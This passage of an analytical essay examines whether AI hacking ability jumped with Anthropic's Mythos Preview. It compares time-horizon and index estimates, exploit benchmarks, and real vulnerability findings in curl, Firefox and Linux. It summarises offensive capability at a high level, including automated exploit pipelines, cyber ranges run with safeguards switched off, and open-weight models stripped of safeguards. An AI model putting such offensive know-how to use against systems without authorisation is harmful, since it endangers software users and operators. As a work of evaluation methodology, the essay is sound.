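| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software engineering | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

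The estimates that start in 2024 are fairly close, though they use different tasks and success rates (Lyptus used 50%). AISI's estimate also does not depend on any one model, since leaving out one at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It seems safe to say that horizons were doubling about every five months before Mythos Preview, and that a trend line with a much longer doubling time would make almost any 2026 model look like a jump.

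The scale is much weaker for long tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six. A model's 80% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, so its success rate never fell that far. AISI's results therefore show that the model was above the trend line but can't show how many months ahead it was.

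### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Measuring the lead takes harder tests and some way of combining them. Epoch AI's indexes do this by placing models and test questions on the same scale. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which includes an index for mathematics built this way, the chance that a model solves a question is

P = σ(a × (θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

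Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate rises to 88% for a model two units above the difficulty, 98% at four units, and 99% at five. A large gain in ability hardly changes the score on an easy question, so most of the index's information about the best models has to come from hard questions.

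Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen security benchmarks, and the best scores on them had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released just over two weeks later, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's own test, in which models attack 405 smart contracts (programs on the Ethereum blockchain) that real attackers had exploited.

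The index mostly measures exploitation, so the seven-month figure is little evidence about finding flaws. Epoch AI could not include the April version's successes on Cooling Tower because AISI gave no average number of steps for it, so the figure may even be slightly too low for exploitation.

Anthropic's own index covers general ability. The company adapted Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was one point above the same line, less than a month ahead. A general change in Anthropic's pace would probably have raised both models' scores, unless Opus 4.7 came too early to benefit from it.

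The Mythos Preview system card also reports how much Anthropic's progress sped up. Anthropic chose a breakpoint, fitted one line before it and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure reflects little more than the jump itself, so it should not be extrapolated. Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would last. It also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, which left large error bars on the model's score.

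*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from about a month after the announcement, reaches a very different answer. Its author fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the best public scores on each hacking benchmark before Mythos Preview. (The odds are successes per failure, so a score of 75% has odds of three to one. Using their logarithm keeps the line from running past 100%.) The author then resampled the data many times, each time taking the median lead across benchmarks. The median estimate was 0.75 months for Mythos Preview and 1.36 months for GPT-5.5, and the 90th percentile estimates were only 2.6 and 4.8 months.

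| Analysis | What it covers | Mythos Preview's lead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Hacking, mostly exploitation | 7 months | 3 to 13 months |
| Anthropic's index | General ability, compared with Anthropic's own models | About 5 months | Large error bars |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, compared with all developers' models | 1 to 2 months | −1 to 4.5 months |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Hacking, several benchmarks pooled | 0.75 months | 2.6 months at the 90th percentile |

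### Why the estimates disagree

The two hacking estimates use different benchmarks. The pooled estimate relies on AISI's tests, a Microsoft test of writing rules that detect attacks, and CyberGym. Its author considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on the trend. Epoch AI later judged that CyberGym was probably close to saturated by then, so a near-tie was expected even if one model was much better. The pooled estimate did not include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which models could still score much higher.

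The median lead also tends to be small when only a few benchmarks are hard enough to show a difference. Suppose a model leads by 0, 0, 1, 8 and 9 months on five benchmarks. The median lead is one month and the average is 3.6. Using the median limits the effect of one freak score, but here it would also ignore the size of the leads on the two benchmarks that were still hard enough to separate the models.

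The estimates also cover different checkpoints. *How good is Mythos?* cites AISI's range results as evidence that the model had not saturated every test. At the time, AISI had published range results only for the older checkpoint. The claim was correct for that checkpoint, but Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger one.

Most of the disagreement about general ability comes from the choice of trend line. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, which were not always the best available. On Epoch AI's public index, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, when the trend line for all developers was at 157.1, so Anthropic's best public model was almost two months behind. Part of Anthropic's jump was therefore catching up. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored between 160.4 and 161.5 on the public index, which is one to two months ahead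 of the trend line for all developers and well within the normal scatter around it.

Its author also raises the problem of how to date a model that a developer holds back. The other models are dated by their public release, but Mythos Preview is dated by its announcement. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February, and the public got Claude Fable 5, a successor with filters, on 9 June. Dating Mythos Preview a month earlier adds a month to its lead. The earliest date is best for judging what AI can do, and the public release date is best for judging what an ordinary customer can buy. Either way, the earlier models on the line need the same kind of date.

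Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to exploitation because it includes the version that partners received and tests that could still separate the best models. A lead of several months looks right, though three months fits the data about as well as ten. The lead in general ability was probably a month or two, too small to count as a break in the trend. But Epoch AI published its index in June, two months after Anthropic had to decide. In April, the public benchmarks could not have shown whether the rise broke the trend, and outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for much of it. A developer that wants others to believe such a claim needs to have hard, independent tests ready before the model is finished.

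### Why steady progress can look sudden

An attack with many steps can go from impossible to routine while the underlying skill improves only gradually. In a hypothetical attack with 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones, the first failure ends the attempt. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, its chance of finishing is p³², and the average number of steps it completes is p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

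| Reliability per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |

A rise in a model's success rate from 90% to 98% would look modest on a test of single steps, but a chart of completed attacks would show the model going from almost never finishing to finishing half the time.

AISI's results roughly follow this pattern. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, which corresponds to 95.3% reliability per step and a 21% chance of finishing. It finished none of its ten attempts, which would happen about one time in eleven with that chance. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to 97.6% reliability and a 46% chance of finishing, and it finished three of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint finished six of ten, which would take about 98.4% reliability. The failure rate per step fell from 4.7%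 for Opus 4.6 to 1.6% for the newer checkpoint, which is a big improvement but much less dramatic than the rise from no completed attacks to six.

These percentages are only illustrations, because some steps are much harder than others and a model can often retry. Before any model finished the whole attack, Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, as *How good is Mythos?* points out. A developer that also counts steps will therefore get more warning than one that watches only completed attacks.

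Researchers had a similar argument about language models several years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. If abilities do appear this way, nobody can predict a dangerous one from smaller models.

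Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharp rises often came from the scoring. A test that demands an exactly correct sum gives no credit for getting four digits out of five right, so it behaves like the 32-step attack. When they gave partial credit, the sudden rises in arithmetic scores became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option highest on a multiple-choice question.

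Later work supports parts of both positions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) compared public models from many families and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. But Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Partial credit makes many jumps predictable, but probably not all.

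A jump in completed attacks is dangerous even if reliability per step rose smoothly, because an intruder who controls a company's whole network can do the same damage either way. But developers may be able to use partial scores to forecast that a model is close to completing an attack, before completion rates show that it can.

### What caused the rise

A larger token budget at run time can produce an apparent jump without any change in the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens instead of two million. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent pace. Some of the gain must come from giving the model a second try. Even so, an analyst who raised the budget between two models could easily report a jump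 larger than Mythos Preview's.

Differences in token budget can't explain AISI's result, because AISI gave every model the same 2.5 million tokens. But GPT-5.5 costs a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview, according to *How good is Mythos?*, so it could do far more work for the same money. Comparing the models at equal cost would shrink Mythos Preview's lead and might reverse it on some tests.

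Model size may also explain the jump. Anthropic has not said how large Mythos Preview is, but its high price per token is consistent with an unusually large model. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line also fits this explanation. If size were the main cause, the jump would be a one-off gain, and progress would continue at the old pace from a higher level until someone built a still larger model.

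Anthropic credits the gains to human research. It traced the gains it could identify to specific advances and interviewed the people involved, who had made those advances without much help from AI. It gave external reviewers more detail but didn't make the specifics public, so most outsiders can't check this explanation.

Anthropic looked into whether AI had sped up the research, because if it had, each better model would help build the next one and the trend could keep getting steeper. Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, since experiments also need computing power. It added that Mythos Preview's effect on later models had not yet shown up, so the question was still open for those models.

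A secret at one company can't fully explain the rise, because OpenAI's models improved at nearly the same time. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert tasks. GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, solved 71.4%, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 68.6% in the same comparison, according to gentic.news. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In AISI's view, hacking ability was growing as a by-product of better reasoning, programming and independent work.

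General improvement probably explains much of the rise, but not all of it. On the general index, GPT-5.5 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5.5, was 1.6 points above the trend line, or little more than a month ahead. On the cyber index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead and Mythos Preview seven. Hacking ability therefore seems to have improved faster than general ability. One possible reason is that small gains in reliability make long attacks much more likely to succeed.

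Training methods could be another reason, and the closest precedent is the speed-up of 2024. To test whether that speed-up was a real break, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of ability, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact pace is uncertain.

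The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming problems. A computer can check the answers to these, so developers can train models on huge numbers of them using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. An exploit is just as easy to check, since it either retrieves the secret or doesn't, so hacking should benefit from the same methods.

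Nobody has isolated the cause of even the 2024 break. Reasoning, reinforcement learning and larger run-time budgets all arrived within a few months of each other, and the timing doesn't clearly fit any of them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the break in April 2024 on its own index and in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. *I’m confused by the change in the METR trend* puts METR's change earlier, around February or March 2024, and points out that the first model to reason natively came out only in September. Training on human ratings fits even worse, because developers had used it since 2022. Since the cause of the 2024 break is still in doubt two years later, any confident explanation of the April 2026 jump is suspect.

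### Whether the rise continued

A single model above the trend line can be an outlier, a one-off step or the start of a steeper trend, and only later models can show which. Over the summer of 2026, the rise looked like a one-off step. Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about two points below the trend line on Epoch AI's general index, which put them almost two months behind it. In the spring, gentic.news had suggested that the near-tie between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview pointed to a ceiling for current designs.

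GPT-6 Astra disproved that in September. It solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, including some that required finding new zero-days, and more than doubled Sol's success rate on the long scenarios of CyScenarioBench. As with Anthropic's index, comparing a model with its own predecessor makes the jump look larger than it was for the field. The best earlier score on CyScenarioBench belonged to Mythos 5, not Sol:

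| Model | Release | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 29.2% | 0.41 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 36.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 59% | 1.44 |

The odds rose by about 40% in the two months to June, then grew about two and a half times in the next three. If the scores are comparable, progress on these attacks sped up again after the pause. Three models are too few to fit a trend, and two companies built them, so the figures don't establish a new doubling time. The perfect ExploitBench score is weaker evidence because, as Goryachev pointed out, OpenAI changed the test method between Sol and Astra.

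The newest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a harder cyber range that AISI built after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for these runs.

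AISI described the change since April as a rapid advance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, went further in the title of its 2026 publication, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The range can't show how large the step was. Sol's result was the lowest possible and the Astra models' was the highest, so the data would fit either a modest or an enormous gain in reliability per step. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The agencies have good evidence that models can now break into better-protected networks, but the range can't measure how many months ahead the models are.

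The doubling times don't help with the newest models either. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved every long task in April, so the same tasks would show only that Astra's horizon is at least as long as Mythos Preview's. A new estimate requires tasks that take experts days or weeks, and timing enough experts on them is slow and expensive.

Epoch AI's general line extends to the end of the year. It reaches 168 points in mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so a model released then would have to score above 174 to be clearly ahead of trend. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index from 4 November. An analyst comparing a newer score with this line would first need to recalculate the older scores by the new method. Otherwise, a difference caused by the method could be mistaken for a change in the models'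 ability.

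## Checking a claimed jump against real software

A model that breaks the trend on benchmarks may still find few flaws in the software that people use. Benchmark tasks have known answers and often come with hints or weakened defences. In deployed code, nobody knows how many flaws remain, and a finding is of little use until the maintainer agrees that it is real. Deployed code is therefore a better test of whether a model is useful, but it makes models harder to compare, because a team that reports 100 flaws rather than 20 may have a better model or may just have searched for longer.

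For Mythos Preview, the evidence from real software is fairly strong on exploitation and much weaker on discovery.

### The surge in recorded flaws

Epoch AI examined 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and counted their high- and critical-severity entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow, because flaws take time to reach the catalogue. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

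The delay also makes the April figure harder to interpret. Partners received the model on 7 April, so some of that month's entries probably came from earlier searches, perhaps with older models such as Opus 4.6, which had already found a batch of flaws in Firefox.

Anthropic's most striking examples were very old bugs. Besides the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. According to Anthropic, many of the other bugs it found were ten or twenty years old. A bug's age is good evidence that human reviewers and conventional tools had missed it, but weak evidence that earlier AI models would have, since few people had spent much money using those models to search old code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber later found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

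The OpenBSD search also shows that the price of a single discovery can be misleading. Anthropic made about a thousand runs for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so neither figure is exactly the cost of finding the bug.

The partners' own reports were favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new class of flaw. Amazon Web Services found it better than previous models and used it to strengthen code the company had already tested heavily. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that AI models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised, simulated attacks) in under three weeks. The estimate covered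 several leading models, including OpenAI's, so it is not evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good.

Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites, both found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first. Their opinions are informed because they used the model on their own code, but both companies are Anthropic's partners. Epoch AI's summary of their opinions also includes no count of what an older model found in the same code for the same money.

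### The spending explanation

Along with access to the model, Anthropic offered Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in usage credits, built tools to speed up the search for flaws, and had partners share what worked. An even split among the first 50 partners would have given each up to $2 million in credits. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent this much on looking.

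More searching can easily look like more skill. Suppose that an old model has a 1% chance of finding a certain flaw in one run, that a new model has a 5% chance, and that runs are independent. As with pass@k, the chance of finding the flaw at least once grows with the number of runs:

| Runs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | Almost 100% |

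A company that used to make 10 runs with the old model and now makes 100 with the new one would see its chance of finding the flaw rise from 10% to 99%. It would probably credit the new model, but 100 runs with the old one would have raised the chance to 63%. With 500 runs each, the two models are almost indistinguishable, even though the new one is five times as likely to find the flaw in a single run. Extra runs can't help a model that has no chance of finding the flaw, so they can explain a jump only if earlier models already had some of the skill.

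*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. A comparison of two later models gives more direct evidence about whether ability jumped. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers tests on off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found, so that test did not show Sol finding serious bugs that its predecessor could not.

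Flaw counts in the Linux kernel are another hint, because anyone can search the kernel with any model. By September, recorded flaws were approaching 2,000 per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, and maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed". TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that Kroah-Hartman had published a graph of the steep rise. Better models surely contributed to the rise, but so did the growing number of people using them.

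Better tools can also produce a surge. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security* found that the GPT-5.6 family was better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws. But Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, also found that using its own software around the model made a substantial difference compared with giving the model raw code. In NCC Group's *Mythos* (2026), David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group argued that a good model with an inadequate test setup will produce inadequate results. Both firms sell this kind of expertise, though their view fits the benchmark results with different agent software.

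### What curl's maintainers found

The curl project tested Mythos Preview on its own code, which is among the most heavily audited in the world. The maintainers had reportedly already checked that code with several AI code scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability, and four of its other reports were false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more issues, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools had.

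Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, which seems right. But Mythos Preview was at a disadvantage because it searched curl after earlier tools had found the easier bugs and the maintainers had fixed them. If just one real flaw remained, even a perfect model would have found only one. A fair test would have run Mythos Preview on the version of curl from before the other scans and checked whether it found the same bugs more cheaply.

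A test built from bugs that Mythos Preview discovered has the opposite bias. Mythos Preview would start with a perfect record, and other models would get no credit for finding bugs that it had missed. A fair set of bugs has to come from another source, such as human researchers or the combined findings of all the models being compared.

Although four of the five reports were false positives, five reports are a small burden for a maintainer. The curl maintainers remarked on how few false positives there were, and Cloudflare had the same impression of its own results. Epoch AI suggests that skill at exploitation helps reduce false positives, since a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. The practical gain in discovery may therefore be less wasted work, even if the model finds few flaws that older models could not.

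### Whether small models can do the same

AISLE, a security startup, made the boldest argument against a jump in AI's ability to find vulnerabilities. It took vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap open-weight models. According to the summary under dominicq's post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, all eight models detected the flaw used in Anthropic's showcase attack on FreeBSD, an operating system for servers. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

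The experiment shows that small models can recognise a serious flaw when given the right code. This matters to defenders, who can divide a program into thousands of pieces and pay a cheap model to read each one. But AISLE knew which piece to isolate only because Mythos Preview had already found the flaw. A commenter on the post rightly objected that this changes the task a great deal, because most of the difficulty in searching a large program comes from the code that has no flaws.

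Two models can get the same score on a test made up only of flawed functions (named blocks of code), even if one would raise far more false alarms on real software. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions, ten of them with serious flaws. A small model recognises nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions. That makes about 5,000 false alarms, so a maintainer would have to read more than 500 reports for each real flaw. A stronger model also recognises nine but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the sound functions, which makes about 50 false alarms, or between five and six for each real flaw.

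A fair comparison would have the small models search all of FreeBSD, divided up automatically, and would count their false alarms as well as the vulnerabilities they find. They might still do well, since their low price leaves money for second and third checks. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well as the leading ones but needed more scaffolding from the person prompting it. The comparison should include the work that goes into that scaffolding, including any time an expert spends choosing the code.

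AISLE's experiment tested whether small models could recognize the vulnerabilities, so it is not evidence that they can write the exploits. Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could do both. Its FreeBSD exploit gave an attacker without an account full control of the server over the network, and one of its browser exploits combined four vulnerabilities to break out of two layers of protection.

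### Exploits for Firefox

Anthropic's best-known comparison of exploitation skill used Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 1% of its attempts. The Mythos Preview system card reports a 72% success rate for the new model on a test based on the same version of the browser.

The jump is real, but the 72% needs qualifying. The test ran part of Firefox without some of the browser's critical defences, so success did not mean taking over an ordinary user's computer. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes also relied on two particular bugs, and when Anthropic removed them, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%. Mozilla had already fixed both, and a model might have learned about them from its training data.

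Mythos Preview repeatedly picked out the two most useful Firefox bugs from a larger set and built working exploits for them. This skill is valuable because an attacker needs only one way in, and citing only the 4.4% leaves it out. Citing only the 72%, however, gives the impression that the model could exploit most Firefox bugs. The 4.4% is also not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 1%, because the two bugs were still available in Opus 4.6's attempts.

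A later Anthropic study used flaws that were already public, which is closer to what attackers do when they work backwards from a patch. According to Epoch AI, earlier models could rarely turn such a flaw into an exploit that ran code of the attacker's choosing, while Mythos Preview often could, even with very little information about the flaw. Epoch AI did not add the results to its cyber index, partly because nobody knew how many of the flaws could be exploited.

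Outside researchers have since seen similar progress in other models. Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron had earlier tested Opus 4.6, and he repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, reporting the results in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. With only limited nudges from him, the model wrote an exploit for the part of a recent Chrome version that processes web pages. He called this a "huge jump" in three months. Researchers at Searchlight Cyber had the same model search the source code of WordPress, the website software. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the model found a flaw and turned it into an attack that could run code on the server, in just over ten hours and for about $25.

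In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI was more reserved about that model family, concluding that the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. This is compatible with Pedhapati's result, because Pedhapati gave the model some help and an exploit for one part of a browser is only a piece of a complete attack. Both successes are also single cases, published because they worked.

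### Exploits for Linux

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel comes closer to separating skill from spending because the company ran the search twice. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI's account of the work, describes an automatic system in which some agents look for suspicious code and others analyse it, reproduce the flaw, test whether they can exploit it, and write a patch. The system searches for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with a limited account on a machine gain full control of it. An attacker must first get onto the machine some other way.

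Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the numbers for each stage of the October run. The system started with 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines. It then wrote 1,169 working exploits against a standard version of Linux with its protections on. Many of these targeted variants of the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them into 948 distinct vulnerabilities. Counting all 1,169 exploits would have made the headline number 23% higher.

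The model behind this run was GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 flaws in July with the same research setup, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports from OpenAI's announcement. The later run also cost more:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-6 Cyber, October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 | 5.7 times |
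| Cost of using the model | $513,690 | $1.21 million | 2.4 times |
| Cost per flaw | About $3,090 | $1,279 | 59% lower |

The number of exploits rose 5.7-fold because OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much money and each dollar produced 2.4 times as many exploits. A headline that gives only the exploit counts, 948 and 166, therefore makes the model's improvement look more than twice as large as it was per dollar.

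That calculation probably still underestimates the newer model. Searches usually find the easiest flaws first, so the first half of a budget tends to produce more than half of the results. If GPT-6 Cyber had stopped after $513,690, it would probably have exploited more than the roughly 400 flaws that its average cost implies. It also worked on a kernel that had received three more months of fixes, although developers may have added new flaws in that time. On the other hand, OpenAI sets its own prices, and a lower price per token would make a model look more skilled per dollar. Token counts for both runs would help show how much pricing affects the comparison.

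OpenAI judged the results itself, but a working exploit leaves less room for opinion than a written bug report. About a third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion by the end of the work (also noted in Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). Some of that discussion came from other developers who had found the bugs independently. The model had written patches for all 948 flaws, but only a small share had reached the kernel by then.

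GPT-6 Cyber's Firefox results have more outside confirmation. The model produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. It also showed that 30 known issues were worse than people had thought. These results are strong evidence that the model is useful to a maintainer, but weaker evidence of a jump in ability, because OpenAI gave no figure for an older model searching the same version of Firefox on the same budget.

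The size of an improvement also depends heavily on the test. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). That is about 1.5 times as many successes, compared with 2.4 times as many per dollar on Linux. The two comparisons use different older models, but even if they used the same one, a benchmark gain could not be converted into a number of real exploits.

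### A comparison that would separate skill from spending

To find out how much of a surge comes from the model, a tester would give an old model and a new one the same code and budget, then have experts judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. Each comparison above went wrong, or at least became ambiguous, because it didn't meet one of these conditions.

Both models should search the whole of the same version of a real program, and neither should have been trained on later descriptions of its bugs. Neither model should search the code after maintainers have fixed the bugs the other found, as happened at curl. The models should use the same agent software, or each should use the agent software that suits it best, with the cost of building it included. The tester should set the budget in money, since that is what defenders and attackers spend, but also publish the number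 of tokens used and repeat the test with several budgets. If the old model catches up when it gets ten times as much money, the new model is cheaper but can't do anything new.

Blind triage means removing the model's name and rewriting the reports in one format before experts assess them. Otherwise, a maintainer who has heard that a model is brilliant may give its vague reports more time. The experts should merge duplicate reports, rate the severity of each real flaw, and record how long they spent on false reports. A few planted reports, some real and some false, would show how reliable the experts are. A program can do much of the judging of exploits by checking whether they work.

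The published result should be the number of distinct serious flaws found per dollar, with expert hours included in the cost. Semgrep already uses a simpler measure, the cost per true positive, and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on it. That cost can matter more to a security team than the total number of flaws a model finds.

None of the comparisons described here meets all of these conditions. OpenAI's Linux runs used the same setup for two models, but different budgets and slightly different code, and had no blind review. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and Sol the same challenges on real systems. Astra's clear lead is good evidence of a difference in skill, though it does not measure how much a maintainer would gain for a given budget. Anthropic has a private test in which models look for flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects. Epoch AI considers it perhaps the closest thing to a discovery benchmark with room for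 higher scores, but it also measures exploitation, and outsiders can't run it.

A developer could afford the missing experiment, since even OpenAI's larger Linux run cost less than 2% of the credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing. Finding experts with time for triage would be harder. Testing discovery separately would be worthwhile because training for exploitation doesn't always improve discovery. In OpenAI's tests accompanying the August release, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than its parent model, Sol, on reports of newly discovered flaws.

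### What attackers have done so far

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Attacks could then become much more frequent and less predictable. That period began in early December 2026 and lasts until June 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

Predictions of immediate disaster look less accurate. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, when it was close to Mythos Preview on many tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed. Sceptics reasonably cite this against the claim that widely releasing such a model always leads to disaster within weeks. It is a weaker argument for releasing Mythos Preview without restrictions, because partners had the stronger checkpoint and the public got GPT-5.5 with its filters on.

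The attacks that threat intelligence teams have described in detail relied on more ordinary methods. In February 2026, Amazon's team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, not new vulnerabilities, and AI mainly let someone with limited skills work on a large scale. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Both campaigns came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so attackers did not need a model that capable to do harm.

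More recently, The Hacker News described growing abuse of open-weight models from which users had stripped the safeguards. These models don't have to match the best ones to be useful. PentesterLab (2026) described how a researcher used a model running on their own computer to find a previously unknown flaw in myVesta, a control panel for web servers, in less than eight hours. The developers patched the flaw, but an attacker could run the same search, and no AI company would be able to notice or stop it.

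Threat reports inevitably miss some AI-assisted attacks because they cover only attacks that somebody detected, and a finished exploit usually doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. AI companies can look for misuse on their own services but not on other people's computers. The absence of a known catastrophe therefore rules out very large and visible effects, but not a moderate rise in successful break-ins.

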